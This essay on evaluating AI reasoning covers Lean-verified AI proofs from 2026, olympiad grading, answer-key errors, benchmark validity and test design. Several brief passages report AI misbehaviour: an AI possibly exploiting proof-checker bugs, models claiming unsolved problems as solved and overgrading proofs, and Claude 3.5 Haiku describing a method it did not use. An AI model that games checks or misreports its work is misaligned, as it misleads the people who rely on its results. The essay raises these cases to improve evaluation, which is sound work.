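The kernel can also contain mistakes. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that past bugs allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and thinks that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining flaws. The usual precaution is to run the proof through several checkers written by different people. When Aaronson wrote in November 2026, people had retracted several AI results, but none with a Lean proof.

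### Final answers and full solutions

Many tests of mathematical ability do not check proofs. On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and graders see only that number. A solver can get it right with an argument that proves nothing. For example, suppose you mark some points on a circle, join every pair with a straight line, and want to find the largest number of regions the lines can make inside the circle. For one, two, three and four points, the answers are 1, 2, 4 and 8. Someone who guesses that the number always doubles will answer 16 for five points, which is right. For six points the same guess gives 32, but the right answer is 31.

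In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models the six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which require full proofs. They ran the test within hours of the problems' release, so the models could not have trained on published solutions. Experts graded the proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored about as well as top human competitors on contests with numerical answers, earned about 25% of the points. Every other model earned less than 5%.

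The olympiad is harder than the contests with numerical answers, so the difference in grading does not explain the whole gap. But a final answer can hide the kinds of errors the models made. They skipped steps, relied on unproved assumptions and generalised from a few small cases, as in the example of the circle. They also claimed to have solved the problems. When the researchers asked models to grade the solutions, the scores were up to 20 times too high, so a proof could evidently be convincing in style without being complete.

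In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and people graded every step. A year later, Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores for their systems on the 2026 problems, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got a perfect score, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*.

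Olympiad problems are designed for school students to solve in a few hours. A group of mathematicians set up First Proof to test AI on research problems instead. A pilot round in February 2026 had mixed results, with companies' internal systems doing far better than their public models. The second round, in June, was limited to publicly available models and had ten problems. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports that ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five. A system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University solved six or seven. It was built around the same ChatGPT model but could use others, including Claude and Gemini, when that model got stuck.

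The scores are uncertain because people had to decide what counted as a proof, and some solutions were borderline. Paid experts met for two days and accepted a solution if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix, the standard that journals use for "accept with minor revisions". Checking the solutions in Lean would have removed the uncertainty, but Lean would also have rejected every proof with a gap, however small. A person who leaves out a routine step has usually still reasoned well, so a rejection by Lean is weaker evidence about reasoning than an acceptance.

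### The theorems of autumn 2026

From September to November 2026, AI systems proved or otherwise settled three of the most famous conjectures in mathematics and computer science. All three results have Lean proofs.

The first concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could "blow up", meaning that its speeds become infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof by an internal AI system that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released a proof that it can happen without any outside force. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes their heavy use of AI and links to their Lean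 proof.

OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the two do not correspond. The theorem is still proved, because Lean checked a complete argument for it, but that check doesn't establish whether the written argument is valid. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 correctly and then described a method it had not used.

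In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to find even a slightly better approximation than the standard method gives, which roughly means that no fast general method for doing so is likely to exist. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, links to its Lean proof and quotes text messages from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years towards proving the conjecture. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". Codes of this kind turn a short message into a long string, so that someone can detect errors by reading only a few positions. She called this one "some alien craziness" rather than either of the two codes she would have expected.

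Moshkovitz also found the paper almost unreadable. She complained of irrelevant citations and needed an AI model to gather claims scattered through the paper. If she had judged the proof by how much it resembled good mathematical writing, she would have had to reject it.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that the number of primes up to n is very close to what we would expect if each whole number x had an independent 1/ln(x) chance of being prime. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis made with the company's models. The proof has about 17 million lines of Lean and no version written for people. Torres reports that Alpöge's written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

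The next day, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain Lean and its main library certified the proof as correct. Their checks covered each of the risks described above:

- The statement came from the library and not from Alpöge. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had published a formal statement of the hypothesis the year before, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit this proof.
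- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
- The proof adds no axioms of its own. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that it depends only on Lean's three standard ones.
- Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one, provided that standard set theory is consistent.

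People do not yet understand the proof. Tao ranked the three results announced that day by how well people had "digested" them, and put this one last. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that believing a theorem because Lean accepted it is basically an appeal to authority, and that he does not know such a result is true until he has studied it himself. That is a reasonable standard for a mathematician's own understanding, but the proof's steps follow from one another whether or not anyone has read them.

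On the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted another draft proof of the hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. It was 940 pages long, and an expert had already spent months on it. According to Torres, Vakil wrote about eight hours later that readers had found problems in the draft with the help of AI models. Anyone who judged the two proofs by how much they resembled ordinary mathematics would have preferred Masullo's.

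### What a new theorem adds

A checked proof shows that an argument is valid, but a system can obtain a valid argument by copying it. The main ideas in the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, were already available. Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains that the formal proof follows a 1995 account of the original proof by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor. Turning that account into 13 million lines of Lean took a lot of work, and the AI had to fill in many details, but it didn't have to discover the argument.

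A proof of an open problem could not have been copied whole, because nobody had written it down. For the same reason, programmers could not have supplied it in advance, as they did with every reply in Block's lookup table. However, someone has to check that the problem was open. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It had instead found solutions that were already in the literature, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

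| Result | How people know it is valid | Was the argument already published? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's ten Erdős problems (2025) | Existing literature | Yes |
| Unit distance counterexample (May 2026) | Mathematicians read it | No |
| Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean (September 2026) | Proof checker | Yes, in outline |
| Unique Games Conjecture (October 2026) | Proof checker | No |
| Riemann hypothesis (November 2026) | Several proof checkers | No |

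The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős proposed an upper limit in 1946, and an OpenAI model found a counterexample. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof by an AI model.

Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the tools in the proof were not new, though their use on this problem seemed to be. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said the model had not invented anything fundamentally new but had "executed like an amazing mathematician". This gives some support to the sceptical view that the model only recombined known text. But most human proofs also combine known tools, and combining them validly requires inference, because a mathematician has to work out which ones apply and why.

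The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is harder to describe as recombination if Moshkovitz is right that its code is completely new. She was giving her first impressions on the night the proof was released, when nobody yet understood it. Later readers may find that the code resembles something in an older paper. Still, few people know the existing codes better than she does, and she did not recognise it.

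Blind search can't explain these results either. In principle, a program could find any Lean proof by generating every possible string and running the checker on each one. The three lines of the proof about whales contain about 40 characters. If each could be any of 50 symbols, there would be 50⁴⁰, or about 10⁶⁸, strings of that length. A proof with millions of lines is far beyond such a search. The system must have had some way of choosing valid and useful steps much more often than chance would. Shieber used the same kind of argument against lookup tables, and it makes these theorems much stronger evidence of inference than a human-like conversation.

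### What a proof leaves open

The finished proof does not show how the system found it. Torres cites a report that Alpöge spent months working with Claude and guiding it with expert knowledge, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. A proof checker treats both kinds of result alike, and it cannot be used to determine who deserves credit for the ideas. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, 2026) reports Buckmaster's claim that OpenAI took up its Navier–Stokes method after hearing about Buckmaster and Alpöge's unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

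A finished proof also omits the failed attempts. Suppose a model proposes a valid next step only 10% of the time, and its attempts are independent. Its chance of getting 100 steps right in a row is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. If a checker rejects every invalid step and the model gets up to 100 attempts per step, it will complete the proof more than 99% of the time. These figures are invented, and a real proof also needs steps that lead towards the result, but they show how a checker can make a system much more reliable than the model inside it. The proof is evidence about the whole system, which may include a model, a checker and a mathematician.

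Another limitation of published theorems as evidence is that companies choose which ones to announce. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that three days after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. So many successes can't be flukes, but we can't tell from them how often the systems fail. First Proof is more informative about the failure rate because its organisers chose the ten problems in advance.

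The theorems also provide little evidence about how well the same systems reason about informal matters. In law, politics or everyday planning, people can't state most premises precisely enough for Lean, and no program can reject each bad step. A model that depends on a checker may do much worse without one. Success on hard problems doesn't guarantee success on easy ones, since Kelly and colleagues found that the best models still sometimes miscounted mugs in a picture. But the evidence doesn't show that the ability fails to carry over either, so researchers have to test informal reasoning separately.

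### Errors in the answer key

Outside formal mathematics, evaluators usually compare a model's answers with answers written by experts. This works only if the experts' answers are right. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert up to about a day. The model got the right final answer on 49 of them. The researchers at first marked several of these answers wrong, but the model had found errors in the human solutions.

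If an answer key contains human errors, a system can score higher by making the same errors. Suppose a key to 50 questions contains four mistakes. A system that answers every question correctly will score 46, or 92%, while one that repeats the four mistakes and gets the rest right will score 50. The second system looks better because it is more human-like. If evaluators test only that system, they may never notice the mistakes, because its answers all match the key. Evaluators should therefore recheck some of the answers that match the key as well as those that don't.

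Mathematicians' shared beliefs can mislead them in a similar way. Quanta Magazine describes a mathematical object, found with the help of AI, that an influential 1996 paper had said could not exist. Mathematicians now think the paper was wrong. Melanie Matchett Wood, a mathematician at Harvard, suggested that people had made little progress on the unit distance problem because they believed Erdős's conjecture was true. Evaluators who had used expert opinion as the answer key for either question would have marked the correct answer wrong.

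## Reviews of benchmark practice and proposed standards

A benchmark whose answer key is entirely correct can still fail to measure the ability it was designed to test. Researchers have recently checked how well benchmark designers guard against this, and several groups have proposed stricter standards, most of them borrowed from psychology.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed language-model benchmarks for construct validity. They began with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. GPT-4o mini then screened out papers that did not test what language models can do, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445 of the remaining 522. Of these, 18.5% were about reasoning.

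| What the designers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they were testing | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with other benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Reported uncertainty or used a statistical test | 16.0% |

Most benchmarks came with a definition, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested. Only about 41% of the benchmarks therefore had a widely accepted definition. A contested definition is still better than none, because without one, two benchmarks for "reasoning" could test different things and nobody would notice. Bean and colleagues suggest that when a definition is contested, designers should at least say what they do not count, for example that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning.

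The lack of statistics matters whenever someone compares two models. If one model answers 82 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 78, the standard error of each score is about 4 percentage points, using the formula √(p(1 − p)/n) for a proportion p from n questions. If the models' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is nearly 6 points, so a gap of 4 could easily be due to chance.

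Many benchmark designers also used whatever questions were easy to get. For example, people take the American Invitational Mathematics Examination without calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Bean and colleagues point out that a good score on such questions would not predict success with larger numbers.

Bean and colleagues examine GSM8K in detail as an example. *GSM-Symbolic* later turned its school mathematics problems into templates. GSM8K's designers said that the problems were difficult because they required both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but did not measure the two separately. The problems also require arithmetic, and models do markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, which suggests contamination. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics, but that anyone who treats a score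 as evidence of logical reasoning needs to justify that inference.

The review's percentages are imprecise because reviewers sometimes coded the same paper differently. When pairs of reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean giving the same answer about 76% of the time. The review also covers nothing after 2024 and omits benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper.

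*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) offers designers a classic check from psychology. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models' scores on them should rise and fall together, and should be less closely related to scores for other abilities. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that agreement between benchmarks is not enough, since scores on many tests may rise together simply because larger models trained on more text do better at most things.

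### Measurement invariance

Sühr and colleagues argue that using a test psychologists have already validated does not avoid these problems, because psychologists validate a test for a particular population. A college entrance exam designed for teenagers would be a poor test of young children, and language models differ from teenagers much more than young children do.

To compare two groups, a test needs measurement invariance, which means that the link between its questions and the ability is the same in both. In a simple model, the score on question i is

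Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ,

where ξ is the test-taker's ability, λᵢ is how strongly the score depends on it, αᵢ is the expected score when ξ is zero, and εᵢ is random error. Measurement invariance requires people and models with the same ability to have the same distribution of scores, so α and λ must not differ between them.

Suppose that people with ability ξ score 20 + 10ξ on average on a test. Models have seen many similar questions during training, so their average is 70 + 2ξ. A model with an ability of 1 will score 72, and someone who interprets that score using the formula for people will conclude that its ability is 5.2. The test works well for people, and no one could detect the mistake from the score alone.

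*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) compared the answers of 56 models to a 300-item personality questionnaire with those of 20,993 people. A respondent who tends to agree with everything will agree with both "I worry about things", which counts towards neuroticism, and "I keep my cool", which counts against it.

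Let θ be a respondent's true level of a trait, b the respondent's bias towards high answers, and m the middle of the scale. Apart from random error, the average answer is θ + b to items that count towards the trait and 2m − θ + b to items that count against it. On a scale from 1 to 5, with m = 3, an anxious person and an agreeable model might look like this:

| | θ | b | Items for neuroticism | Items against neuroticism |
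|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious person | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Model that tends to agree | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

On a questionnaire with only the first kind of item, the two would score as equally neurotic. With both kinds, researchers can separate the trait from the bias. Respondents' averages on the two kinds of item will be negatively correlated if respondents differ mainly in the trait, and positively correlated if they differ mainly in bias. Across the five traits, the correlation ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 among people and from +0.61 to +0.81 among models. Meyer and colleagues estimate that bias explains 9–16% of the variation between people and 81–90% of the variation between models. Five models gave the same number for every item.

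The questionnaire therefore measures personality differences between people, but in models it mostly measures something else. The problem may be smaller in the strongest systems. Of the 56 models, 46 were open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The other ten were proprietary and less biased, though still more biased than people.

A reasoning test can have the same fault, as with Llama 3.2 3B's tendency to call syllogisms incorrect whether or not they were valid.

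Researchers disagree about how strictly to require measurement invariance. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites researchers who consider the strict version too restrictive, and notes that a well-known index of human values fails it across countries. But that failure is a reason to compare countries more carefully, and it does not make comparisons with models any safer. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) requires invariance only when researchers compare groups and treat a difference in scores as a difference in the underlying ability. A developer can count how many problems a model solves without establishing measurement invariance, but would need it to claim that the model has an IQ of 130.

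Sühr and colleagues also accept that benchmarks have been very useful for comparing models. When researchers built new test sets for two popular image benchmarks, models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed much the same. An engineer can therefore choose the better model without knowing what ability the benchmark measures. However, the rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, so their stability does not support comparisons between models and people.

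### Benchmarks without human answers

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to rely less on human tests. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, complain that many benchmarks meant to measure human-likeness contain too little data from humans. They distinguish human-level systems, which do as well as people, from human-like ones, which also share people's errors, doubts and disagreements.

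One study used 30 questions, each with one official answer, from each of nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, moral permissibility and other people's beliefs. The 117 participants rated every answer option on a slider from 0 to 100 and said how confident they were. Each question received about ten responses. On average, people's answers matched the official one 69.7% of the time. Agreement ranged from 88% on simple ethical questions to 45% on whether a remark was supportive, where guessing would give 50%. For example, the official answer for "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" was "unsupportive", but people gave the remark an average of 69 out of 100 for supportiveness.

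Average agreement of 70% with a benchmark's official answers could mean that people split 70 to 30 on every question, with the majority always favouring the official answer. It could also mean that everyone accepts the official answer to 70% of the questions and rejects it for the rest. Ying and colleagues found both divided opinions and official answers that most people rejected. They therefore recommend comparing a model with the full distribution of people's answers, including how sure each person is, instead of with a single label.

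This is a sensible way to measure human-likeness, but it would be a bad way to measure validity. Labels based on the answers of Evans and colleagues' students would have marked many invalid arguments as valid. Ying and colleagues recognise this, and say that copying human errors may be counterproductive in tasks such as proving theorems. One of their nine benchmarks, in which people reason about situations that break the ordinary rules of the world, seems to be a borderline case. People agreed with its official answers 73% of the time. Some of the disagreement may come from bad labels, but some may come from people failing to set aside what they know.

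### Definitions of general ability based on people

Some researchers still define general ability in terms of human cognition. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They argue that any definition has to start with people because people are the only existing example of general intelligence. They base their tests on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of data on correlations between test scores. The theory divides human intelligence into broad and narrow abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope that testing the narrow ones separately will prevent a system's strength in one from masking its weakness in another.

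Each of the ten areas counts for 10% of the score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% in total, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. For reasoning about new problems, GPT-4 got 0 of the 10 points and GPT-5 got 7. Both got 0 for storing new long-term memories.

The total is therefore not a measure of reasoning. A system could draw every inference correctly and still lose points for a slow reaction time or a poor sense of rhythm. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the definition for building on a long tradition of test design and for specifying whom it compares machines with. It adds that the definition leaves open whether performance in response to prompts is enough. Measurement invariance is also a problem, because the theory's categories come from how abilities vary together in people, and abilities may group differently in models.

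*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a similar framework of ten faculties, including memory, attention and social cognition. It defines reasoning as drawing valid conclusions by applying logical principles. Burnell and colleagues start from human cognition because psychologists and neuroscientists have studied it for decades, and because a system that could do everything people can would be a historic milestone. They acknowledge that some human faculties may not matter for machines, and that machines may have abilities people lack.

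Evaluators would use the framework in three steps:

1. They test the system on many private tasks for each faculty.
2. They give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, with the same instructions and tools.
3. They report, for each faculty, what percentage of those people the system outperforms.

The framework covers what a system can do but not how, so a system that reasons unlike a human could get the top score. In Ying and colleagues' terms, the framework measures human-level ability. But a high percentile does not guarantee valid reasoning. If most people fail a set of syllogisms, a system can outperform nearly all of them while making many mistakes, so evaluators should report accuracy as well.

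Burnell and colleagues say existing benchmarks leave large gaps, especially for learning, attention, social cognition and awareness of one's own thinking. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public contest to build the missing tests.

### Inflated human baselines

Any comparison with people depends on which people take the test and how researchers combine their answers. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019) reports that some benchmark designers averaged the scores of individual judges, some took a majority vote, and some tested researchers who had helped to create the benchmark. These methods can give very different baselines. If five people each have an independent 80% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, their majority answer will be right about 94% of the time. A model that scores 90% would then do better than any of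 the five but fall below a human baseline set by majority vote.

In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2021) uses "anthropofabulation" for a broader version of this mistake, which is measuring other minds by a human standard that people themselves do not meet. He thinks it comes from trusting introspection and tradition, which present human thought as more rational than experiments have found it to be.

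Some psychologists compared children and chimpanzees under unfair conditions. The children sat on a familiar adult's lap and interacted with their own species, while the chimpanzees faced a human stranger through a plastic screen. Researchers overlooked this unfairness because they assumed that human performance could not depend on such help, and so saw no reason to give it to the chimpanzees.

Buckner finds similar bias in common criticisms of neural networks, such as the complaint that nobody can see how they reach their decisions. He replies that people's decisions are opaque too. He also warns against saying that a system lacks "real" or "genuine" learning, because a critic can raise the standard whenever a system meets it. Some critics held that real learners must be able to justify what they have learned from formal definitions, but Buckner points out that children would fail this standard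 when they learn to walk.

Buckner wrote about networks for images and games and deliberately left language aside, but his warning also applies to belief bias in language models, where Lampinen and colleagues gave critics a similar reply. The warning has less force when the claim is about validity, because the fact that people make the same mistake shows only that the model is no worse than people.

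### Standards from the study of babies and animals

Melanie Mitchell proposes six principles for testing machines in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, and was still promoting them in August 2026, in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). In summary, they are:

1. Watch for your own tendency to see human qualities in other things. A monkey that appears to smile happily may be terrified.
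2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and run controls for other strategies that could produce the same behaviour. Pfungst did this with Clever Hans.
3. Vary the test items to see whether the ability is robust and general.
4. Be curious about the mechanism behind a score.
5. Distinguish performance from competence. The psychologist Jean Piaget concluded that babies under about nine months do not know that hidden objects still exist, because they do not search for them. Later researchers argued that these babies may know it but forget to search, or be unable to coordinate the movements.
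6. Analyse the errors, and take negative results seriously.

Mitchell considers the second principle perhaps the most important and says that AI researchers largely ignore it. She partly blames AI conferences, which often dismiss attempts to repeat or extend earlier experiments as "incremental".

She credits the developmental psychologist Michael Frank with the comparison behind her approach. Frank asks readers to imagine meeting an alien intelligence and having to find out whether it understands causes or other minds. Psychologists face much the same problem with young children. According to Ying and colleagues, Frank recommends testing language models in careful, incremental steps, while Ivanova's guidelines emphasise construct validity and controlled experiments. Rane and colleagues draw their principles from research on animals and use transitive inference as a case study.

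These methods suit machines because they do not assume that the subject thinks like an adult human. When applied to machines, the methods also need a control for contamination, because a model, unlike a baby, may have been trained on earlier papers about the experiment.

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, make a related proposal for AI agents, which take a series of actions in a changing environment. They imagine two negotiators who win the same discount, one by finding shared interests and the other by making threats, so that a record of outcomes would not distinguish them. Cherep and colleagues recommend observing an agent's behaviour, changing its surroundings, and seeing what it does differently.

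Cherep and colleagues give an example from simulated robots. A simple mechanism that moved a robot's joints in a fixed rhythm was competitive with trained neural networks on the usual benchmarks. When researchers added noise to the sensors, the networks did much worse, but the simple mechanism was unaffected because it did not use the sensors. Researchers would not have seen this difference from the benchmark scores alone. Cherep and colleagues also repeat a lesson from animal research, that failing to detect an ability does not prove it is absent.

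### A test plan for transitive inference

These standards are easier to judge when applied to a particular claim, such as "this model can do transitive inference". If Tov is taller than Rel and Rel is taller than Sim, then Tov is taller than Sim. The claim needs a more precise form before anyone can test it:

> Given pairwise comparisons of up to seven things, the model can answer whether one is greater than another when the answer follows from the comparisons, and outputs "cannot tell" when it does not.

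The tester should also decide in advance whether the model may write a chain of thought, and report results with and without one separately.

The next step is to look for shortcuts. Suppose the things are A to G in descending order of height, and the statements compare only neighbours: A is taller than B, B is taller than C, and so on. That leaves 15 pairs that the statements do not compare directly. A program could ignore the chain and count how often each thing is the taller or the shorter one. A is only ever taller and G is only ever shorter, so the program would get all nine pairs involving A or G right. Guessing on the other six would get about three more right, for a score of about 80% without any inference.

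The main questions should therefore use only the six inner pairs, such as B and E. The tester should shuffle the statements so that taller things don't tend to come first, and should word about half of them with "shorter". Using newly invented names rules out recall of a particular puzzle. Half the questions should reverse the pair, asking whether E is taller than B, so that a model can't do well by always answering "yes".

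The table lists conditions for the question "Is B taller than E?", each with 400 new questions. The thresholds are a matter of judgement, but the tester has to fix them before seeing any results.

| Condition | Right answer | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about a stated pair, such as B and C | Yes | None, but a score below 95% makes the other results hard to interpret |
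| Ask about B and E | Yes | Below 90% |
| Reverse every comparison | No | Below 90% |
| Delete the statement linking C and D | Cannot tell | Below 90% |
| Replace "is taller than" with "admires" | Cannot tell | Below 90% |
| Use real animals in an unrealistic order of size | Whatever the statements imply | More than 5 points below the score with invented names |

The questions about stated pairs test for auxiliary demands. A model that cannot find a comparison in the text may fail the other questions for that reason, and the tester should then simplify the wording and start again. Reversing the comparisons tests whether the answer changes when logic requires it to. The "admires" condition tests whether the model combines statements only when the relation allows it, because B can admire C and C can admire D without B admiring D. The questions about animals test for belief bias, provided the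 instructions say to assume the statements are true.

No single condition is enough. A program that always answers "cannot tell" would get full marks when a link is missing or the relation is "admires", but fail the rest. With 400 questions, a score near 90% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the tester should also decide beforehand how to treat a borderline result.

Sühr and colleagues quote the psychologist Paul Meehl, who wanted tests to put a theory in "grave danger". This plan does so, because a system that relies on counting, word order, familiar puzzles or a default answer should fail at least one condition. By Gilestro's standard, sceptics should likewise agree beforehand that passing every condition would count against their view, or name another shortcut for the tester to rule out.

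Testing longer chains would show how far the ability extends. A gradual decline would be only weak evidence against it, since small errors add up over a long chain, as in the Tower of Hanoi. If the model's weights are available, researchers could also change its internal representation of one comparison and check whether the answer changes to match.

The plan includes no human baseline because the claim is about what follows from the statements. A claim that the model works out what follows as well as people do would need a baseline from ordinary people given the same instructions, examples and time. The model also does not have to find the same questions difficult as people do.

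If a model passed every condition except "admires", the result would support the narrower claim that it can combine comparisons of height, but not that it can identify when that kind of inference is valid.
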